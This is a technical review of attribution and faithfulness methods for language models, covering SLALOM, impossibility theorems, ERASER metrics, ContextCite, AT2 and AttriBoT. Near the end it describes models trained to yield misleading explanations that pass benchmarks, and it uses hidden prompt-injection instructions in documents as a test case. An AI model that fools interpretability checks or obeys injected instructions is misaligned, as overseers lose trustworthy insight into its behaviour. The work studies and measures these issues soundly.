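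LIME and KernelSHAP approximate a model with an additive function, which sums a fixed weight for each token. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2024) proves that a Transformer without position information can't represent such a function, apart from trivial cases that are constant or depend only on the first token.

The proof uses a text that repeats one word, such as "perfect", k times. Every position starts with the same embedding, so every position has the same value vector. The attention weights sum to 1, so each head outputs that vector for any k. The positions remain identical in every later layer, so the final output is the same for one "perfect" as for ten. An additive function would add the word's weight ten times for the text with ten. The proof covers any number of heads and layers, and both causal and bidirectional models.

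Real language models have position information, which Leemann and colleagues admit could in theory let a model distinguish texts of different lengths. They argue that a network of reasonable size still couldn't undo the softmax for every possible text, because the number of texts grows exponentially with length. This argument isn't fully convincing, because the network wouldn't have to treat each text separately. An attention head could average the tokens' weights, and a feed-forward network could approximately multiply the average by the text's length.

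The theorem also requires the additive function to match the model on texts of every length, but many explanation methods replace words and keep the length fixed. A head that attends equally to every position outputs a plain average, which is additive when the length is fixed. The theorem is therefore consistent with the nearly linear behaviour of Lopardo and colleagues' classifier, and it doesn't prove that a linear surrogate must fit badly on a particular prompt.

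The experiments are more relevant to models in use. Leemann and colleagues trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, all with position information, on artificial texts in which each word had a fixed weight. They then tested the models on texts that repeated the word "perfect". The outputs should have increased as the text got longer, but they stayed almost constant. Simple fully connected networks captured the increase fairly well. KernelSHAP overestimated the word's weight in short texts and underestimated it in long ones. Some of the failure may be because these repetitive texts are unlike most of the training data.

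Their proposed replacement, SLALOM, gives each token two numbers, a value cₜ and an importance sₜ. For a yes-or-no prediction, the surrogate is

log-odds = Σ over t of αₜ cₜ, where αₜ is the softmax of the importances

This has the same form as the one-head classifier above. A token's value is the log-odds it would produce alone, and its importance determines its weight relative to the other tokens.

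SLALOM can describe the bridge prompt almost exactly. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of 2.2, and 0.1 to −2.2. If the rest of the prompt is treated as one unit with value −2.2 and importance 0, and sentences A and B each have a value of 2.2 and an importance of 5, SLALOM predicts "1932" with probability 0.10 when neither sentence is present and 0.90 when either or both are.

But SLALOM can't describe two facts that are useful only together. If A or B alone leaves the log-odds at −2.2, each must have a value of −2.2. Any weighted average of these values is also −2.2, so the predicted log-odds can't rise when both are present.

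Leemann and colleagues tested SLALOM on sentiment classifiers by deleting up to ten random tokens and predicting how the output would change. Its squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next-best method, which used AttnLRP scores as a linear model. But in a test that added the highest-scoring tokens first, SLALOM's token rankings were only about as good as KernelSHAP's. Additive scores may therefore be adequate for ranking tokens even when they predict the size of an effect poorly. With 5,000 samples, this version of SLALOM took 3.8 seconds per text, compared with 11.6 for KernelSHAP and 0.02 for AttnLRP.

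### Different models with the same scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit for methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, as in integrated gradients, but here the baseline output can be an average over many inputs. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

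Two models each have a single input x and a baseline of 0. The first outputs x. The second outputs 1.5x until x = 0.8, where it reaches 1.2, and then falls with a slope of −1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so any method that satisfies completeness gives x a score of 1 in both. But their gradients at x = 1 differ. The gradient is 1 in the first model and −1 in the second, so a small increase in x raises the first output and lowers the second.

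The theorem generalises this example. A user wants to tell, from the attribution alone, which of two behaviours a model has when one feature varies within a small range around its actual value. For any decision rule, the chance of a correct answer for the worst-case model with the first behaviour and the same chance for the second add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

The proof makes two assumptions:

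- The feature varies continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the small range. (Bilodeau and colleagues say the result extends to features with enough distinct values.)
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Because the guarantee concerns the worst case, a method could still do well on typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, none of which contained text. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test of whether a feature mattered locally or which way to change it. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

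The theorem doesn't directly cover Shapley values for sentences, because a sentence is either present or deleted and can't vary over a small range. A similar ambiguity still arises, because models that behave differently can have the same Shapley values. For example, a second model might give "1932" a probability of 0.9 with both copies, 0.5 with either one and 0.1 with neither. A and B each have a Shapley value of 0.4 in both models, but deleting A lowers the probability by 0.4 in the second model and doesn't change it in the original.

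Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They call an explanation informative if the functions that match both it and the prediction form a less complex set than those that match the prediction alone. They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels. A gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the gradient fixes only the function's slope at one point. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

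Gradients and SHAP can both become informative under extra conditions, for example if the model's slope and curvature are limited for gradients, or if the model uses shallow trees for SHAP. An explanation can also become informative if it is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the input. Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations are meaningless without such additions. This seems too sweeping for a trained language model, which is far from an arbitrary function, but it is another reason to report how well a surrogate fits, and on which edits.

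Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and answering it by running the model repeatedly. To find out whether a feature has any effect within a range of width δ, the user tries n random values and checks whether the output moves. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, the chance of detecting an effect of at least ε is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time, and the test never gives a false positive. Checking ten features jointly takes about 20,000 runs to reach a similar detection rate.

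Questions about text can be easier to answer because the edits of interest are often few. For example, the four runs behind the bridge table are enough to answer every question about deleting A, B or both. To check whether a legal answer depends on a person's name, a user can try 20 other names, repeating the runs if the answers vary. If the answer never changes, that result covers only those 20 names, and extending it to others requires an assumption like the limit on L. Such an assumption is hard to justify for text because changing one word can reverse an answer.

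## How faithfulness is measured and why the measures disagree

Nobody knows the true attribution for a language model's output, so researchers usually test an attribution by removing the few units with the highest scores, or by keeping only those units. If the scores are faithful, removing the units should change the output a lot, and keeping only them should change it little. The reported advantages of AttnLRP, GIM and DeltaTrace all come from tests of this kind.

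### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two measures that much later work uses. Let r be the set of units with the highest scores, and p the probability that the model gives to its original output:

comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without r)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(r alone)

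A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Both numbers depend on how many units r contains, so DeYoung and colleagues average each over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Comprehensiveness measured in log-probability is also called top-k drop. A deletion curve plots p as the highest-scoring units are removed one by one, and an insertion curve plots p as they are added to an empty input. The area under either curve summarizes it as a single number.

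Suppose the bridge prompt has an irrelevant third sentence, C. The probability of "1932" is 0.9 if A or B is present and 0.1 otherwise. The table compares three rankings of the sentences, with averages over the top one and the top two.

| Ranking | Deletion curve | Comprehensiveness | Insertion curve | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
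| A, C, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.4 |

The ranking A, C, B has perfect sufficiency because A alone supports the answer, but it has the worst possible comprehensiveness because B remains after A and C are deleted. Both scores are correct, since sufficiency measures whether the chosen text is enough and comprehensiveness measures whether it includes all the evidence.

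Other measures depend on the size of the scores as well as their ranking. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* includes infidelity, which is the error when the scores are used to predict how the output changes across a set of altered inputs. The linear datamodeling score, common in work on source passages, instead checks whether the predicted and actual outputs have the same order. Tests with the same name can also have opposite scales. A low deletion score was good in the DeltaTrace tests, but some papers measure the damage done by deletion, so a high score is good.

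*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which studies image classifiers, describes a check that doesn't use removal. It adds random noise to a model's layers and measures how much the attribution changes. An attribution that stays the same when the model is badly damaged can't depend much on what the model learned. But passing this check doesn't show that an attribution is faithful, because a wrong attribution can change too.

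### Inputs the model never learned to handle

Most of these tests run the model on text with pieces missing, which is often out of distribution. Sara Hooker and colleagues had argued that performance might then drop because the input is unfamiliar, not because information was lost. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument isn't strong enough, because for a given trained model, replacing part of the input is clearly what caused the drop.

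Their own objection is that a model's response to unfamiliar text depends partly on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights, which people don't expect to affect an explanation. Suppose two training runs produce classifiers that judge single words as positive or negative, and both rate "delightful" 0.95 positive. To measure the word's importance, we replace it with a mask token, which never appeared in the training examples, and see how much the rating drops. If the first classifier rates the mask token 0.5 and the second rates it 0.9, the importance of "delightful" is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, even though both may have learned exactly the same thing about the word.

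Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They removed the same random tokens each way and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell least with mask tokens and attention masks. Replacing embeddings with zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than mask tokens did, and averaging over plausible replacement words regularly lowered it by more than 10 points more than the best method did.

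They take a larger loss as a sign that the input is further out of distribution. This seems reasonable for zero vectors but less so for replacement words, because a fluent replacement can change the meaning of a sentence and therefore the correct answer.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that unnatural text may trigger unrelated behaviour, such as a refusal, in large language models. These models may also fall back on what they learned in training, as in the Berlin example.

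### Removal tests favour removal methods

If a test deletes the single highest-scoring unit and measures the drop in probability, no method can beat leave-one-out, because its top unit is by definition the one whose deletion causes the largest drop. This is fine if the user wants to know the effect of a deletion, but leave-one-out has already measured that, so the test adds nothing. The score is misleading if it is meant to measure faithfulness in general.

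The advantage is less certain with larger sets of units, but it doesn't disappear. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, gradients and LIME on their seven datasets, and LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six. On five, attention agreed best with the passages that human annotators had marked. LIME learns its scores by removing words and recording the output, so its success on a test that removes words is weak evidence that it describes the model better in other ways.

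Hase and colleagues searched directly for the set of tokens that scores best on each test. Their method starts from a random set, swaps tokens, and keeps each swap that improves the score. Using about 1,000 model passes per explanation, it beat LIME by up to 21 points on comprehensiveness. Even a crude search, which tries random sets and keeps the best one, beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons.

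These searches find better answers to a narrow question. On a dataset of medical trial reports, the best sets for sufficiency made the model about 21 points more confident than the full text did, presumably because the search had left out text that counted against the prediction. Such a selection strongly supports the prediction but poorly reflects how the model weighed all the text.

### What the remedies cost

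Researchers have tried to make altered inputs less strange, either by changing the model or by changing what replaces the missing text.

| Remedy | How it works | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining (ROAR) | Remove the top-scoring tokens throughout the dataset and train a new model | A new model for each attribution method and each share of tokens removed |
| Training on altered inputs | Add a copy of each training example with most tokens removed | Batches twice as large, and a small loss of accuracy |
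| Fine-tuning (F-Fidelity) | Adapt a trained model to altered inputs before testing | Hours for each model and dataset |
| Natural replacements | Fill the gaps with plausible text and average the results | Many more model runs, and the new text may restore or contradict the missing information |

ROAR scores an attribution method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether a single explanation is right. It also tests retrained models rather than the original one. If every document in a dataset stated its key fact twice, a model retrained without the first copies would learn to use the second ones. The ROAR score would then imply that the first copies hardly mattered, even if the original model had relied on them.

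Hase and colleagues prefer training on altered inputs because the model being tested then makes the predictions itself. This training lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets and raised accuracy on altered inputs by up to 23 points. Many attribution scores got worse after the training. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of their random search fell from 56 to 32, which suggests that much of the original score came from the model's response to unfamiliar inputs.

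This remedy takes little compute for a small classifier, but it's usually impossible for a large language model that someone else has trained. Fine-tuning a copy produces a different model from the one in use.

### Agreement with edits the model was trained on

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn this concern into a definition. An attribution is faithful, for a given set of edits and a tolerance ξ, if it meets two conditions:

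1. Agreement: for every edit in the set, the change in the output that the scores predict is within ξ of the change that occurs.
2. Validity: the model's training included edits of this kind, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

By this definition, gradients on an ordinary model may fail agreement because they describe the effect of tiny changes to the input, while the user usually cares about the effect of removing a word. Removal methods may fail validity because ordinary next-token training doesn't include text with gaps.

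Steerling-8B's developers score each token by masking it and measuring the change in the output. The model learns by restoring text in which mask tokens have replaced random words, so a masked word is a familiar input, and the model has learned to handle a position with no information.

The choice of edits matters as much as the training. Suppose masking sentences in a model trained this way gives the probabilities in the bridge table. Leave-one-out scores of 0 then match the effect of masking either sentence alone but not of masking both, while Shapley values of 0.4 match only the effect of masking both. If the set includes all three edits, the best possible pair of scores is 0.27 each, which is off by 0.27 on every edit.

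Validity removes one source of error, but an additive explanation still can't fit a repeated fact. The definition is still better than a general claim of faithfulness because researchers must specify the edits and the acceptable error. Meeting the definition requires control over training. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because of this difference in computing power, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making the model interpretable.

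### Comparing explanations with random tokens

A comprehensiveness of 0.5 is hard to interpret on its own. If removing any tenth of the words lowers the probability by 0.5, an attribution that achieves the same drop is no better than a random choice of words. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also reported results for random scores. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) uses the comparison with chance as its measure, and repeats it with two ways of removing text.

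They keep the top-scoring tokens, remove or replace the rest, and calculate how much of the original signal remains:

share retained = [s(kept tokens) − s(empty input)] / [s(full input) − s(empty input)]

Here s is the model's score for its prediction. They then do the same with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of these sets that the explanation beats.

One example is the review "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", which a model rates 0.78 positive, compared with 0.50 for an empty review. The explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words leaves "gorgeous seductive", which scores 0.72, so the explanation retains 0.22/0.28 = 0.79 of the increase over the empty review. Replacing the other words with tokens from other reviews instead gives "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61, and the retained share falls to 0.11/0.28 =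 0.39. The win rate falls from 92% to 68%.

Basu and Chakraborty avoid replacement tokens that give away the label, and describe their method as an in-distribution alternative to deletion. But replacement keeps the length of the text but not its grammar, as in "Gorgeous a seductive an", so it's better to treat deletion and replacement as different kinds of damage than to assume that replacement is correct.

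They tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: short and long film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb), news topics (AG News), and judging whether one sentence implies another (e-SNLI). Each explanation consisted of the top 20% of tokens by attention or by gradient. They count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence of faithfulness. For attention, switching from deletion to replacement changed the verdict in 5 of 28 cases:

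| Model and task | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2, AG News | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1, IMDb | 52.5% | 75.3% |

The gap of 44 points for Llama 3.2 is unusually large. On the three tasks with short texts, the median gap was 1.7 points, and 23 of the 28 verdicts stayed the same. But for Llama 3.2, which method looks better depends on the test. Gradients had a win rate of about 83% under both tests, which was slightly below attention's rate under deletion and almost twice attention's rate under replacement.

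On the long film reviews, replacement gave higher win rates than deletion for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it too badly for the remaining words to help. A third method, putting an "unknown" token in each gap, did not work for GPT-2, where attention's win rate on short reviews fell to 13%, from 60% under deletion. Mask tokens were among the best choices for BERT, so a test that works well for one type of model can work badly for another.

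Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had a win rate below 50%, which is worse than random. Fourteen of these were gradient explanations. In some short reviews, the gradient gave its highest score to "a" and ignored words such as "gorgeous" and "witty". But nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, and the published confidence intervals for other cases extend two to six points each way, so several of these explanations may be no worse than chance. The formula also counts ties as losses, so even a random explanation would score slightly below 50%.

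The wording of the prompt can matter more than the attribution method or the test. With three versions of the e-SNLI prompt, gradient explanations of GPT-2 had win rates of 15%, 24% and 69%. GPT-2 answered only 31% to 34% of these questions correctly, about the same as guessing among three options, so its explanations may be less stable than those of a model that can do the task.

Human judgement could not replace these tests. On e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty measured how much each explanation overlapped with the words that people had marked as the reason for the answer. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate against random tokens was below 0.04 in absolute value for all three models they checked. With 351 to 493 examples per comparison, they could have missed a weak correlation, but not a strong one.

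Comparison with random sets also reveals inflated raw scores. In a separate test on the reasoning steps of ten large models, Basu and Chakraborty compared raw comprehensiveness with win rates. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of only 19%, because removing almost anything broke the answer. The two measures disagreed in 53 cases, and in 49 of them only the raw score was favourable. Using random sets takes about 50 times as much computation as calculating a single score.

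### Metrics that reward keeping more text

Comparing random scores with real attributions can also reveal a fault in the metric. Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent with soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which use every token's score instead of only the top tokens. The soft sufficiency test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score, and otherwise sets it to zero. It then measures how close the next-token probabilities are to the original ones. Higher sufficiency is better here, unlike in DeYoung and colleagues' version.

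Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, noticed that a method with larger scores keeps more of the text. Their results for Llama on IMDb reviews show how much this matters:

| Scores | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Random scores beat integrated gradients because they kept about 80 words of each review, while integrated gradients kept 18. Soft comprehensiveness didn't correct for this, since both methods scored 0.005 on it. ReAGent's wins in Zhao and Shan's tests may also be partly due to keeping more words.

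The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them the squares, 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The rankings are identical, but the first method keeps 1.5 words on average and the second keeps 1.07. With π at 0.5, α is 1 for the first method and 0.5 for the second, which makes their scores the same. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

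They also propose an attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients. In each layer, it multiplies the value vector of token i by the gradient of the output logit with respect to the attention layer's output, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by an attention score. This score is the raw attention score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, not the softmax weight. The method then sets negative results to 0 and adds up the results from several layers. Using rescaled scores gives credit to tokens that resemble the ones a head attended to, so in the bridge prompt the method could highlight both copies of the year even if the head had read almost entirely from one.

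Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both corrected metrics for Llama. For Mistral, it led on sufficiency, but random scores came first on comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan tried several numbers of layers for each model and dataset and kept the one that did best on these metrics, which gives Grad-ELLM an advantage.

The table below gives averages from further tests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The deletion and insertion columns are based on how often the model's answer flips. The next two columns use the corrected soft metrics but keep the attention weights from the original text, so that removing a token can't redirect attention to the others.

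| Method | Deletion (high is good) | Insertion (low is good) | Sufficiency, fixed attention (high is good) | Comprehensiveness, fixed attention (high is good) | Seconds per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.482 | 0.466 | – |
| Attention | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.569 | 0.516 | 0.31 |
| Gradient | 0.246 | 0.152 | 0.575 | 0.516 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.153 | 0.571 | 0.511 | 6.45 |
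| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.142 | 0.584 | 0.526 | 0.95 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0.574 | 0.532 | 45.20 |
| ReAGent | 0.237 | 0.212 | 0.506 | 0.443 | 17.50 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.269 | 0.175 | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.32 |

Grad-ELLM does not rank first in any of these columns. On the same four tests with Mistral, attention did best on deletion, the plain gradient on insertion and sufficiency, and Grad-ELLM on comprehensiveness. Across the two models, five methods ranked first on at least one test.

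A test can give better scores to a method that resembles it. Value Zeroing, for example, leaves the attention weights unchanged. It did poorly on both corrected metrics in the main tests, where the model could redirect its attention, but had the best comprehensiveness on Llama when the attention weights were fixed. Huang and Chan say that Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound on deletion tests that measure probability, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing a token. That holds at most for removing one token at a time, since single removals can miss the effects of removing several tokens together.

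Huang and Chan limited ReAGent to 32 steps, far fewer than it needed in Zhao and Shan's own tests, so its close-to-random results throughout are not a fair measure of the method.

Results also change with model size. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama, raw attention from the last layer had the best corrected sufficiency, 0.619 against 0.593 for Grad-ELLM, and nearly matched Grad-ELLM on comprehensiveness, 0.416 against 0.420. Random scores had the worst sufficiency, but beat integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input on comprehensiveness. This means there is a problem with either the benchmark or these three established methods, but we can't tell which from these results.

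### Models trained to produce misleading explanations

All of these tests assume that nobody built the model to pass them. A developer who controls training can make each kind of explanation misleading while barely changing the model's ordinary predictions. Pruthi and colleagues did this with attention maps, and Sarpong and Commey cite several attacks that produce arbitrary attribution maps with negligible changes to the prediction. Gradients are vulnerable because they depend on the slope of the output, which can change a lot while the output hardly changes.

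Removal methods have a different weakness, which is that a model can easily recognise text with half its words missing and learn to respond to it differently from ordinary text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that the benchmark scores can also be manipulated. It raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency results for attention, gradient and LIME explanations, and in some cases even for random ones, without changing how well the model did its task.

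A user who suspects manipulation can make edits that leave the input looking ordinary, such as changing one name, because a model can't easily recognize the edited inputs and treat them differently.

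## Accuracy and cost when tracing an answer to the text behind it

Researchers have run removal, gradient and attention methods on the same models to find the sentences in a prompt that led to an answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this task context attribution and distinguishes it from finding sentences that support the answer. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no sentence supports the answer, but context attribution should still identify the misread sentence.

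### Two measures of accuracy

Top-k drop, the log-probability version of comprehensiveness, measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls when we delete the k highest-scoring sentences.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores, not just the highest ones. We choose random sets of sentences to keep, and for each set we add up the scores of the kept sentences. We run the model on each shortened prompt and record the probability of the original answer. The LDS is the rank correlation between the sums and the probabilities, so it is 1 if both rank the shortened prompts in the same order.

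In the bridge prompt, the top-1 drop is 0 for any attribution, because removing one sentence leaves the other copy of the year. The top-2 drop is 2.2. Over the four possible prompts, the LDS is 0.82 if A and B get equal positive scores and 0.58 if A gets all the credit. Leave-one-out gives both sentences 0, so it predicts the same value for every prompt and the correlation is undefined.

### ContextCite

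ContextCite fits a linear surrogate model, as LIME does, but gives every altered prompt the same weight. It works in four steps:

1. Delete each sentence with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Repeat this to get n shortened prompts.
2. Run the model on each one, followed by the question and the original answer, and record the answer's probability p.
3. Convert p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)).
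4. Fit a lasso regression that predicts the logit from which sentences are present. The weights are the scores.

The logit suits a linear fit better than the probability because it has no upper or lower limit.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite uses only 32 shortened prompts. An ordinary regression would need at least 99 to determine 98 weights and a constant. ContextCite uses the lasso, which can work with fewer because most sentences have almost no effect on the answer. Two sentences mattered most here, and deleting both had about the same effect as the sum of deleting each separately, so a linear model fitted well.

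In theory, the number of prompts needed grows in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number of those that matter. Going from 100 to 200 sentences therefore requires only about 15% more prompts if k stays the same. The same runs can also be used to explain any single statement in the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, average attention, the L1 norm of the gradient, and the similarity between sentence embeddings. They explained answers from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA (questions about whole Wikipedia articles), HotpotQA and CNN/Daily Mail. With 32 prompts, ContextCite matched or beat every other method across the datasets and models. Using up to 256 prompts could improve its scores further. At k = 1, it could at best tie with leave-one-out.

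The attention scores came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Attention rollout and gradient times input were less effective than the simpler attention and gradient scores. ContextCite also did best in tests on Mistral-7B and in a smaller test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP, especially with few prompts. Its LDS was lower when the units were single words, perhaps because an answer depends on more words than sentences and words depend more on each other.

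Both measures delete text, which favours a method fitted to deletions. Prompt injection provides a test in which the cause of the output is known. When a model follows an instruction that an attacker hid in a document, a good attribution should give that instruction the highest score. ContextCite ranked the instruction first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it ranked the instruction first in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-generated ones.

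In one of the misses on Phi-3-mini, the attack was meant to make the model refuse to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York. The model did refuse, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused without the attack, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

### Where the linear fit fails

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sentences contain the same information. In the bridge example, the logit is 2.2 if any copy of the year remains and −2.2 if none does. With two copies, an equal-weight fit to all possible prompts gives each copy a score of 2.2, ignoring the small lasso penalty. Each further copy halves the score, so with five copies each gets 0.27. A random prompt has a 1 in 32 chance of omitting all five copies, so there is a 36% chance that none of 32 random prompts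 does, which would leave no evidence in the data that the year matters.

A low score is therefore ambiguous. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3-8B correctly names the party of the Australian politician Robert Askin, but the highest score for any sentence is 0.04. The model may have learned the answer in training, or many parts of the article may imply it.

Deleting a sentence can also change what the next one means. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving a few shortened prompts out of the fit and checking how well the scores predict the results on them. This check is worth doing, but if the text states a fact five times, a few extra prompts would probably miss the problem too.

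### AT2: learning which attention heads to trust

ContextCite has to run the model at least 32 times for each new answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid this by learning from ablations once and then using attention weights. Their method, AT2, scores sentence s as

score of s = Σ over layers ℓ and heads h of θ(ℓ, h) × a(ℓ, h, s)

Here a(ℓ, h, s) is the total attention that a head gives to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient θ(ℓ, h) weights that head. If all the coefficients are equal, AT2 reduces to average attention.

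Suppose one attention head gives sentence A a weight of 0.3 and sentence B a weight of 0.05, while another gives A 0.1 and B 0.6. Average attention ranks B first, with 0.325 against 0.2 for A. If AT2 has learned coefficients of 2 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, its weighted sum ranks A first, with 0.61 against 0.16 for B.

To learn the coefficients θ, the team ran the model on 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, masking random tokens each time. They then adjusted θ so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with the logit of the answer's probability. This takes about 64,000 forward runs, as many as explaining 2,000 answers with ContextCite at 32 runs each. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs only 1,024 coefficients, one for each attention head.

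The team tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets of news summaries and questions about documents. On average, AT2 beat average attention and gradient norms on top-5 drop and LDS, and performed about as well as ContextCite's procedure with many ablations. This was true even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for sentences.

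On HotpotQA, AT2 took less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of one backward pass. This includes the time to recompute the attention weights, which fast attention implementations don't store.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe two limits on AT2's accuracy. It adds up separate contributions, so it misses interactions between tokens. Like raw attention, it also can't fully separate the evidence for the word the model chose from the evidence for likely alternatives.

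AT2's success suggests that averaging heads is a large part of why raw attention is unreliable. In a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head in Phi-3.5-mini attended to the three distances in the answer, while two others attended to apparently unrelated text. An average counts all three heads equally. Attention still isn't an explanation by itself, because AT2 needs thousands of ablations to learn which heads predict the effect of removing text. Its scores are best understood as estimates of removal effects that take little compute to produce.

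Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the same idea to image regions. Images differ from text, but the results compare raw attention, gradients and learned attention on one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per ten tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
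| Input gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Learned attention | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Learned attention was about as accurate as AttnLRP and roughly 100 times faster. Random scores have an LDS of 0.31 rather than 0, presumably because they are all positive. With positive scores, keeping more of the input raises the predicted value, and it usually raises the probability of the answer too. Average attention's LDS of 0.40 is therefore only 0.09 higher than that of random scores.

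### AttriBoT: cheaper leave-one-out

AttriBoT speeds up leave-one-out instead of replacing it. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine three main shortcuts.

In a causal model, deleting sentence 60 doesn't affect the vectors for sentences 1 to 59, so the model can reuse its cached results for those sentences. This reuse saves about half the computation in theory. The measured speed-up was 1.6 times, and the scores were the same apart from small rounding errors.

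Coarse-to-fine search deletes whole paragraphs first, selects the few whose deletion has the largest effect, and then deletes single sentences from those. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

**Smaller stand-in models.** A small model measures how each deletion changes the probability of the large model's answer. Its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the 70-billion-parameter model's scores when the small model had 8 billion parameters, and 0.88 when it had 1 billion. The small model can also choose the ten most promising sentences for the large one to rescore. With the 8-billion-parameter model, these ten included 85% of the sentences that the large model scored unusually high.

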